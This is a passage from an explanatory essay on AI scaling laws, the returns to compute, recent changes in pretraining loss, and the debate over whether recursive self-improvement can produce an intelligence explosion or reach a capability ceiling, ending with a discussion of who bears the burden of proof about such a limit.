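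The fitted numbers held up less well. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They estimated the floor, E, at 1.82, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had reported 1.69. One of the users of the original fitting program later confirmed that it had stopped too early. The program had also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

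With the corrected numbers, the formula gives these losses for a model that starts at Chinchilla's size and grows equally in parameters and data:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 1.848 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.831 | 0.013 |

A millionfold increase in computing power halves the loss under the 2020 formula but cuts it by only about 7 per cent under this one. That cut is still more than nine tenths of the error that any predictor could remove.

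### "It keeps working" and "the returns are terrible"

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from these curves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that AI developers put in a million times as much compute and halved the error. Halving it again would take another millionfold increase, he said, and for a third halving "probably it's game over". He accepts that the relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, but considers it a pretty bad one.

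Researchers usually plot scaling laws on axes where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten. The 2020 formula is a straight line on these axes because each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same 11 per cent. On ordinary axes the same curve drops steeply and then looks almost flat. An optimist can read the straight line as reliable progress, but Ord focuses on the fact that each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

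Progress has been steady because spending has grown about as fast as the price of further progress. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* estimates that effective compute, which includes better methods, grows about 12-fold a year. About 40 per cent of that gain came from better algorithms. At 12-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes five and a half years. With hardware alone, which grows about fourfold a year, it would take ten years.

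Forethought doesn't think that better algorithms solve the problem. A year of research cuts the starting amount of compute to about a third, but if a gain in quality needed exponentially more compute before, it still does. The paradox in the title is that scaling has been a huge success even though each step brings poor returns.

The toy crane had diminishing returns too, but a builder whose steel supply doubled every year might not notice them.

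### Why loss is a poor guide to ability

Whether the returns on computing power are terrible also depends on what a model can do with a lower loss. Suppose that a proof takes 100 steps, that one wrong step ruins it, and that errors are independent. A model that gets each step wrong 2 per cent of the time finishes the proof 13 per cent of the time. With an error rate of 1 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and with half a per cent, 61 per cent of the time. A small drop in the error rate can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide changes of this kind.

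The formula doesn't predict when these changes will come. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which loss, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Capability can also rise without a drop in pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

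In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the capability of 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The best such models gained 13.3 points a year. Models with the same pretraining loss still gained 6.9 points a year, so around half of the progress came from something other than better prediction of text. In Ivanov's extreme example of the gap between loss and ability, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss, because the text eventually contains one, yet it could be as capable as you like.

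### Practice and longer running time

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. It works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Each attempt uses compute, so a developer can scale up this training much as it scales up pretraining. Around the same time, developers began to let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more compute for each question.

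AI models improved greatly in the year after March 2025. The best model that month, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, and a year later OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159. Progress sped up on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, around the time that reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such tight conditions.

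The length of software task that METR expects a model to complete half the time also began to grow faster. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it used to double about every seven months, but in recent models it has doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. However, equal multiples don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

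Improving a model's answers by running it for longer is expensive because the cost recurs with every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. Ord gives the example of a puzzle that an early version of o3 worked on. He thinks a hired person would solve it for less than $5, and his ten-year-old child can solve it too. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* is more hopeful. One reader there proposed checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do. If it does, developers are paying more per hour of human work replaced as the tasks get longer.

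Practice through reinforcement learning may also give a large boost only once. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Neither company has shown a second such jump. If the jumps came from introducing large-scale reinforcement learning, there is no reason in this record to expect another doubling from it.

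### OpenAI's record and the drop of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore regards the predictor's loss as the key to progress in AI. OpenAI measured this loss for 13 models on a part of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

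GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving each correct token a 37 per cent chance, and 0.76 corresponds to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

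Most of the fall in loss is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), who work at METR, fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times. Standard scaling laws would instead suggest that the loss should fall by less each year, even if compute grows by the same factor every year.

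So something other than steady growth in compute happened. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which OpenAI did not publish. Without it, nobody outside the company can say how much of the drop came from bigger training runs.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the least exciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and hardware at once. A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. Under the 2020 formula, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times the compute, or a little over two and a half years of hardware growth at fourfold a year. (The exponent came from web pages and the formula has no floor, so the true figure for OpenAI's code could be quite different.)

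Anthropic's record fits this explanation. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which would have left Anthropic with less catching up to do.

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. OpenAI's test set is small and consists of code, which newer models train on more heavily. Ivanov found that code, web text and other writing gave much the same results for open models, which weakens the objection about code but not the one about the test set's size.

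The combined measures of capability show no matching break in 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra running time, so scores can climb while the loss is flat. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But Techkoll reports that he also found large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

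### How much came from better methods?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and better recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. Together, these gains were equivalent to about 44 times the compute over six years, or slightly less than a doubling every year.

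The result comes from small models, and Patel and Han expect the choice of text to matter less for large ones, which have more capacity to absorb poor material. They also think their figure understates the value of the recipes. Much research on model design aimed to stop huge training runs from breaking down, so its main value was to make larger amounts of compute usable, much as high-strength steel made larger cranes practical.

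Magic, a small company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its method let it match the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $500,000. But Magic's gains from adding compute also shrank as its runs grew. A run of roughly 10²¹ operations had a loss of 0.246 bits per byte on private code (a unit that allows for different ways of splitting text into tokens). The next three runs, each about ten times larger, cut the loss by 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008.

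As with cranes, a better design starts a new curve. It can give a developer gains that would otherwise have taken years of hardware growth, but each improvement on the new curve still takes far more computing power than the last. AI systems now do part of the research that finds new methods, so better designs may come faster.

### What became of the predicted plateaus

In the 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance at about 9 × 10²³ operations and a trillion tokens, where two of their formulas would contradict each other. They warned that these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Chinchilla's training run used about two thirds of that compute two years later, Magic exceeded the full amount in 2026 for about $4 million, and progress continued. The apparent ceiling was probably a limit of one training recipe,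 because the contradiction arose from the advice to increase data slowly, which Hoffmann and colleagues overturned.

More recent claims that pretraining had stalled were better supported. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Pretraining did stall at that company, but capability kept rising through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and the loss later fell sharply.

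In 2022 many critics of scaling expected language models to keep making silly blunders however large they became. They were partly right, since models still make such errors, but now on much harder work. FrontierMath is a benchmark of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems. Benjamin Todd, a writer more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September, he reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

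Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and Lean's community confirmed that it is correct (虎嗅网, *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速*, 2026, in Chinese). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

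Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, so this result is strong evidence that machines can exceed people at mathematics. It doesn't show how much compute contributed, because larger training runs, better methods, more practice and longer running time all came at the same time. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check the answers.

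AI systems show more weaknesses in work that is harder to check. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed automated tests. The maintainers wanted more than the tests measured. As late as August, an index described earlier still placed the best models below human experts on abstract visual puzzles.

### Chips, electricity, text and money

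Poor returns slow progress only a little while the inputs keep multiplying, so the supply of inputs matters as much as the scaling exponent. If compute continued to grow fourfold a year, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years.

Electricity supply will not grow that fast. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that their use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists the main obstacles as slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark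 and Finland, developers plan far more data centres than the grids can now support. Even if the electricity available for AI grew tenfold, a thousandfold rise in compute would require chips that do 100 times as much computation per unit of energy.

China has plenty of energy but is short of chips. Huawei makes far fewer than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

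Text could run short as well. If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, 100 times the compute needs ten times the text. Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so a model with a million times its compute would need 1.4 quadrillion. Developers can reuse the same text, but dozens of passes over a small collection work less well than one pass over a larger collection of lower average quality. They can also train on text written by other models. Patel and Han did not test how much this helps. They warn that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if it doesn't help much, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

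Cost is the tightest limit on halving the loss again. A run with a million times the computing power of Magic's $4 million run would cost $4 trillion at constant prices, as much as the IEA expects all data-centre-related investment to total by 2030. Cheaper chips and better methods would take years to reduce that cost.

Cost also stops crane builders long before they reach a physical limit. In the toy model, the last gains in lift before the peak take so much material that most buyers would settle for a smaller crane. AI has far more physical room to grow than cranes do, since Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute could still grow by 24 to 33 orders of magnitude. Yet under the 2020 formula, growth of 24 orders of magnitude would halve the loss only four times, even if the loss had no lower limit.

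### What a steady trend can show about a ceiling

A trend that continues past a supposed ceiling disproves that ceiling, as happened with the conjecture of 2020. It is much weaker evidence that no ceiling exists further up, because a curve that eventually levels off and one that never does can look the same for a long time.

Data from a hundredfold increase in compute can fit a loss curve with a floor almost as well as one without. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which has a floor, gives losses of 1.974 at Chinchilla's compute and 1.886 at 100 times as much. A curve with no floor can pass through the same two points and differ by only 0.008 halfway between them, at ten times Chinchilla's compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the original chart to an accuracy of only about 0.01, so they would probably have missed the difference. At a million times Chinchilla's compute,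 the curve with a floor has fallen to 1.83 and can fall very little further, while the other has fallen to 1.72 and continues towards zero.

Even if the floor for the loss were known, it would not limit ability. A model that predicts text as well as possible can still improve through practice and longer reasoning, as o3 did with the same loss as GPT-4o. Test scores can understate gains in ability because they have a maximum. On FrontierMath, the next models can add at most six points before reaching 100 per cent, however much better they are at mathematics.

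A flat stretch is also weak evidence about future progress. In late 2025, OpenAI's pretraining record included almost three years with little improvement. Extrapolating from that stretch would have missed the steepest fall on the chart, which began a few months later.

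## Can machines that design machines outrun diminishing returns?

AI differs most clearly from cranes in that a crane doesn't help design the next crane. Smaller cranes helped assemble the SK6000, but people designed it, and having a stronger crane doesn't make them better at designing the next one. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. If better AI speeds up that research, the speedup might outweigh diminishing returns.

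### Good's argument and the premise it needs

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each generation of machines designs a better one.

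In Chalmers's fuller version of the argument, a machine more intelligent than the people who built it can design a machine better than any they could design, and so better than itself. Its successor can do the same. The argument depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Without that premise, the machines could keep improving and still gain little overall. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. But Chalmers himself raises the possibility that the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

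These percentages make sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale, and Chalmers admits that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another. He thinks the argument also works for a specific ability, such as programming, if better programmers can create programs that are better at programming.

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says that Turing's ability as a designer was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence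 with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems.

Both objections succeed against the example, but they leave the thesis unproved rather than refuted. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. But one case from the 1940s is poor evidence even for 49 generations.

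### When growth runs away

A simple equation separates the possible outcomes. Let A be the capability of the best AI system, on some agreed scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^k.

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and k sets how strongly present capability drives further improvement. If A starts at 1 and t is in years, the solution is (1 + t/2)² for k = ½, e^t for k = 1, and 1/(1 − t) for k = 2.

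| Years | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

When k is below 1, A's percentage growth rate falls over time. With k = ½, it drops from 100 per cent a year at the start to 17 per cent by year ten. When k = 1, the rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. When k is above 1, the rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity in a finite time. A has no ceiling when k = ½ either, so capability could grow without limit even if it never reached infinity in a finite time.

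The philosopher Nick Bostrom used an explosive growth curve in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his illustrative model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months. It reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite about three days later, at 18 months.

No real quantity follows such a curve all the way to infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population, if it kept growing this way, would become infinite by 2026. Population rose quickly, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in December 2026 it is only a little over 8 billion. The United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

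Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he argues that an explosive curve can describe growth well over a huge range before it fails. Population is one example. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years its growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which is the case k = 2. The curve fit fairly well for most of human history, then failed within decades. So a forecast of infinity is a sign that the model will fail, but it doesn't show how far growth will go first.

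Ord also shows that reaching infinity would require the time between generations to shrink towards zero. If each generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year, and four finite improvements cannot produce an infinite one. The gain could still be large. If successive generations multiplied capability by two, three, four and five, it would rise 120-fold in a year.

### Ideas get harder to find

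The value of k depends partly on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Thorstad reports a 2020 finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues about Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping up this rate of progress took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Medical research has also become less productive. Each billion dollars of it, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

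Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and the rest take longer and longer. The difficulty comes from the pond, so AI researchers would face it too. But total catch can still rise if the number of anglers grows fast enough.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made this reply in 2023. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) sets out their argument. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but anyone with enough chips can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output pays for more AI labour, which finds more ideas, which raise output again.

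Their argument already allows for falling research productivity. Using an estimate from Bloom and colleagues, they assume that doubling research effort improves technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Suppose that doubling the machines and AI workers also raises output directly by a factor of 2^0.68, or about 1.60. Together, the two effects exactly double output. If the direct effect is any stronger, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, and growth accelerates.

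The foundation's essay replies that the 0.32 won't stay constant. It predicts that the value of adding more AI researchers will fall towards zero as their number grows, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. It also argues that growth in the whole economy is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, so slow industries will hold it back even if others progress quickly.

These are good reasons to doubt that the world economy will grow by 30 per cent a year, which Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth. They are weaker reasons to doubt that AI research will accelerate, because it is only one activity and is done mostly on computers. The essay concedes that the argument might work for research and predicts that AI will speed up science.

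### How strong is the feedback now?

Researchers have tried to measure the returns to research effort in AI software, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate if this figure were above 1 and gradually fade if it were below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the subfields the 90 per cent range extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

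Chan and colleagues work out what the central estimates imply. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. With full automation, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. If the series continued, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months, close to Bostrom's 18. Chan and colleagues reject this infinite result because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed.

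If the true figure were 0.73, each doubling would instead take about 21 per cent longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take about eight years. The data don't yet rule out either outcome. The estimates may be too high, because compute was also growing fast in the period they cover, and some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. They may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining. AI researchers are mostly doubtful. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the median respondent in one survey gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI.

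These calculations assume that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 per cent a point since coding agents arrived. The best score rose by about 14 points in the year to March 2026, which would multiply research productivity by about three at 9 per cent a point, or about seven at 15 per cent. By this estimate the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but they think it has been getting stronger.

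OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

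These shares cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Yet people still set the priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell much faster in 2026, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that fall came from the agents' work.

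### Waiting for chips and experiments

Thorstad points out that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, as waiting for experiments would hold back the sped-up Einstein. But AI systems can also shrink the slow part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. More efficient systems let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, while more capable systems take over tasks that only people could do before. If the share of work that needs people falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold.

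The number of AI researchers might not be the main constraint. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI system writes about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day. If expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But even millions of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, and they would all need chips for their experiments.

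In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. In their main model, extra researchers largely can. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers are almost useless without extra compute.

The right model depends on how much developers can learn from small experiments. Scaling laws let them predict some results of a large training run from much smaller ones, which favours the first model. But some methods help only at large scale, so small experiments can't reveal their benefits. Chan and colleagues think the question needs more data, much of which only the AI companies have. Large training runs also take three months or more, so developers would still have to wait for some results even with unlimited chips.

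### Reaching a ceiling sooner

Faster improvement doesn't remove a ceiling. Suppose that capability can't exceed 1,000 times its present level, and that growth slows as it approaches that level:

dA/dt = A^k × (1 − A/1,000).

The ceiling of 1,000 is invented, but the effect of k is the same for any high ceiling:

| k | Years to reach half the ceiling | Years to reach 99 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
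| ½ | 54 | 187 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 1.005 | 1.01 |

Capability gets within 1 per cent of the ceiling in about a year with k = 2 and in almost two centuries with k = ½, but it never passes 1,000 in either case. Similarly, Chan and colleagues expect the returns in real AI research to fall below 1 eventually because progress will run into computational and physical limits.

Those limits may be far away. The earlier estimate by Davidson and colleagues left room for software to become about 10¹³ times as efficient, or 43 doublings. At today's rate of 4.5 months per doubling, that would take 16 years. In the accelerating model it would take less than 19 months, although three-month training runs would probably make that pace impossible. An intelligence explosion could therefore make machines far more capable than people very quickly, even if their capability has a limit.

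But more efficient software, like extra compute, doesn't necessarily bring an equal gain in capability. Thorstad points out that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Ord adds that many models of an intelligence explosion are really models of an "efficiency explosion", because they count how many AI workers a developer can run, not how clever each one is.

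Machines that do research can also find new designs, as engineers did when they replaced one type of crane with another. A new design can remove a limit set by the old design, but not one set by the task itself. Matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing in AI training, illustrates both. The AI-generated method of October 2026 lowered its exponent to the proved minimum, which no future machine can beat.

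## Who bears the burden of proof about the limit?

OpenAI has proved how far a better method can speed up matrix multiplication. Nobody has proved whether machine capability in general has a ceiling, and people on both sides often tell their opponents to do the proving. The legal scholar Richard Gaskins thinks this style of public argument is spreading. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes his summary of it: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Both optimists and sceptics can argue this way because nobody has demonstrated unlimited capability or ruled it out.

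### The duty to support a claim

In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) treats the burden as part of a debate, where it sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. Bodlović (2020) similarly describes it as a duty to support one's position once an opponent challenges it. The old maxim that whoever asserts must prove doesn't always single out one person. In Walton's account, when one person asserts a claim and another denies it, both have something to prove. When the other person merely doubts the claim, the whole burden falls on the one who asserted it. So someone who says that machine capability has a ceiling must argue for that claim, and so must someone who says it has none, but someone who says only that the question is open doesn't have to argue for either.

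The American jurist John Henry Wigmore gave an example in which one side wins by default. A wants M to invest in a property, B is against it, and M will invest only if convinced that it will make money. If nobody says anything, M keeps the money and B gets the desired result, so A has the burden. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford object to carrying this model over from law to ordinary discussion. A court has to reach a verdict, but people who discuss a question may only want to know how confident to be. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* defends the legal model, partly on the ground that Wigmore's investor isn't in court either. But M has a decision to make, and keeping the money is the default. Someone who merely wonders whether capability has a ceiling has no such default, and can give each answer some probability. (Decisions about safety are more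 like M's.)

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* separates the duty to have evidence from the duty to present it. If people care only about the truth, the duty to have evidence is the same for both sides, because whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. The duty to present evidence can be uneven because people have limited time. An astronomer who mentions that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles needn't go through the proof, but a chemist who reports cold fusion should expect to show the data. The chemist's claim is improbable to begin with, which is what many people mean when they say a claim carries a heavy burden of proof.

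### From 1 per cent to 17 per cent

A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before considering the evidence in question. Suppose that a claim has a prior of 1 per cent, and that new evidence is 20 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds in favour start at 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies them by 20, which gives 20 to 99. The new probability is

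20 ÷ (20 + 99) ≈ 0.17, or 17 per cent.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 claims of this kind are true. If such evidence turns up for 80 per cent of the true claims and 4 per cent of the false ones, it turns up for 80 true claims and 396 false ones. Only 80 of those 476 claims, or about 17 per cent, are true.

A claim with a prior of 10 per cent would rise to 69 per cent on the same evidence. To make a 1 per cent claim more likely than not, the evidence has to be more than 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a factor of 20, would raise it to 80 per cent.

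Winning a debate is therefore different from being right. Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, whose audience voted before and after two speakers argued, and the speaker who gained votes won. Someone who raised an audience's confidence from 1 to 17 per cent would have argued very well, but the audience should still think the claim is probably false.

### When "nobody has found a limit" counts as evidence

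Logic textbooks traditionally call it a fallacy to conclude that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false. Walton gives a case where similar reasoning is sensible. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no sign that Bob is a Soviet spy, the investigators can reasonably conclude that he probably isn't one. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat some arguments of this kind as legitimate, and the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound. The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if it existed.

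As the loss curves showed, steady progress can count against a ceiling within the range of compute that developers have tested, but not against one further up. Here is the effect on three possibilities, with invented priors:

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of steady progress so far | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling within the range tested | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| A ceiling beyond that range | 59% | 100% | 95% |
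| No ceiling | 1% | 100% | 2% |

Steady progress almost rules out a low ceiling, but nearly all of the probability lost there shifts to a higher ceiling. The probability of no ceiling rises only from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. A higher ceiling remains 59 times as probable as no ceiling, because steady progress is equally likely under both.

The sceptic's argument is just as weak. No finite set of experiments could show that machine capability is unlimited, even if it were, so the lack of such a demonstration isn't evidence for a ceiling.

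### Why the heavy burden might fall on the optimist

Thorstad puts the burden on those who predict an intelligence explosion, because extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior, require extraordinary evidence. The prediction is extraordinary because it requires very fast growth that lasts until machines are far more intelligent than people. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years. Even doubling every two years, it would take 20 years, which is too slow for what most advocates have in mind. Thorstad doesn't think it is enough to show that such growth is physically possible or consistent with current evidence. For example, Bostrom suggests that a single clever insight about software might produce superintelligence. Thorstad replies that this is possible but that Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely.

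This is a fair standard for a forecast of explosive growth, and the evidence so far doesn't meet it. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to AI research was not yet strong enough to make progress accelerate by itself. But Thorstad's argument concerns speed and persistence, and a machine could reach a thousand times human performance slowly. Unlimited capability doesn't require an explosion either, since a quantity can grow without limit while its percentage growth rate falls. But the no-limit claim does require improvement to continue through every level, so Thorstad's doubts about persistence apply fully to it.

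In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) identify three assumptions that anyone predicting that AI will soon match people and transform society has to defend. The first is that intelligence is possible without biology and that people can recognise it. The second is that the historical process will stay much the same over the long term, and the third is that technology will continue to improve exponentially. If the assumptions were independent, someone who was 80 per cent sure of each could be only 51 per cent sure of all three. Fisher and Severini call this burden high but not impossible to meet, except for those who make the strongest forecasts, because they also claim to be certain.

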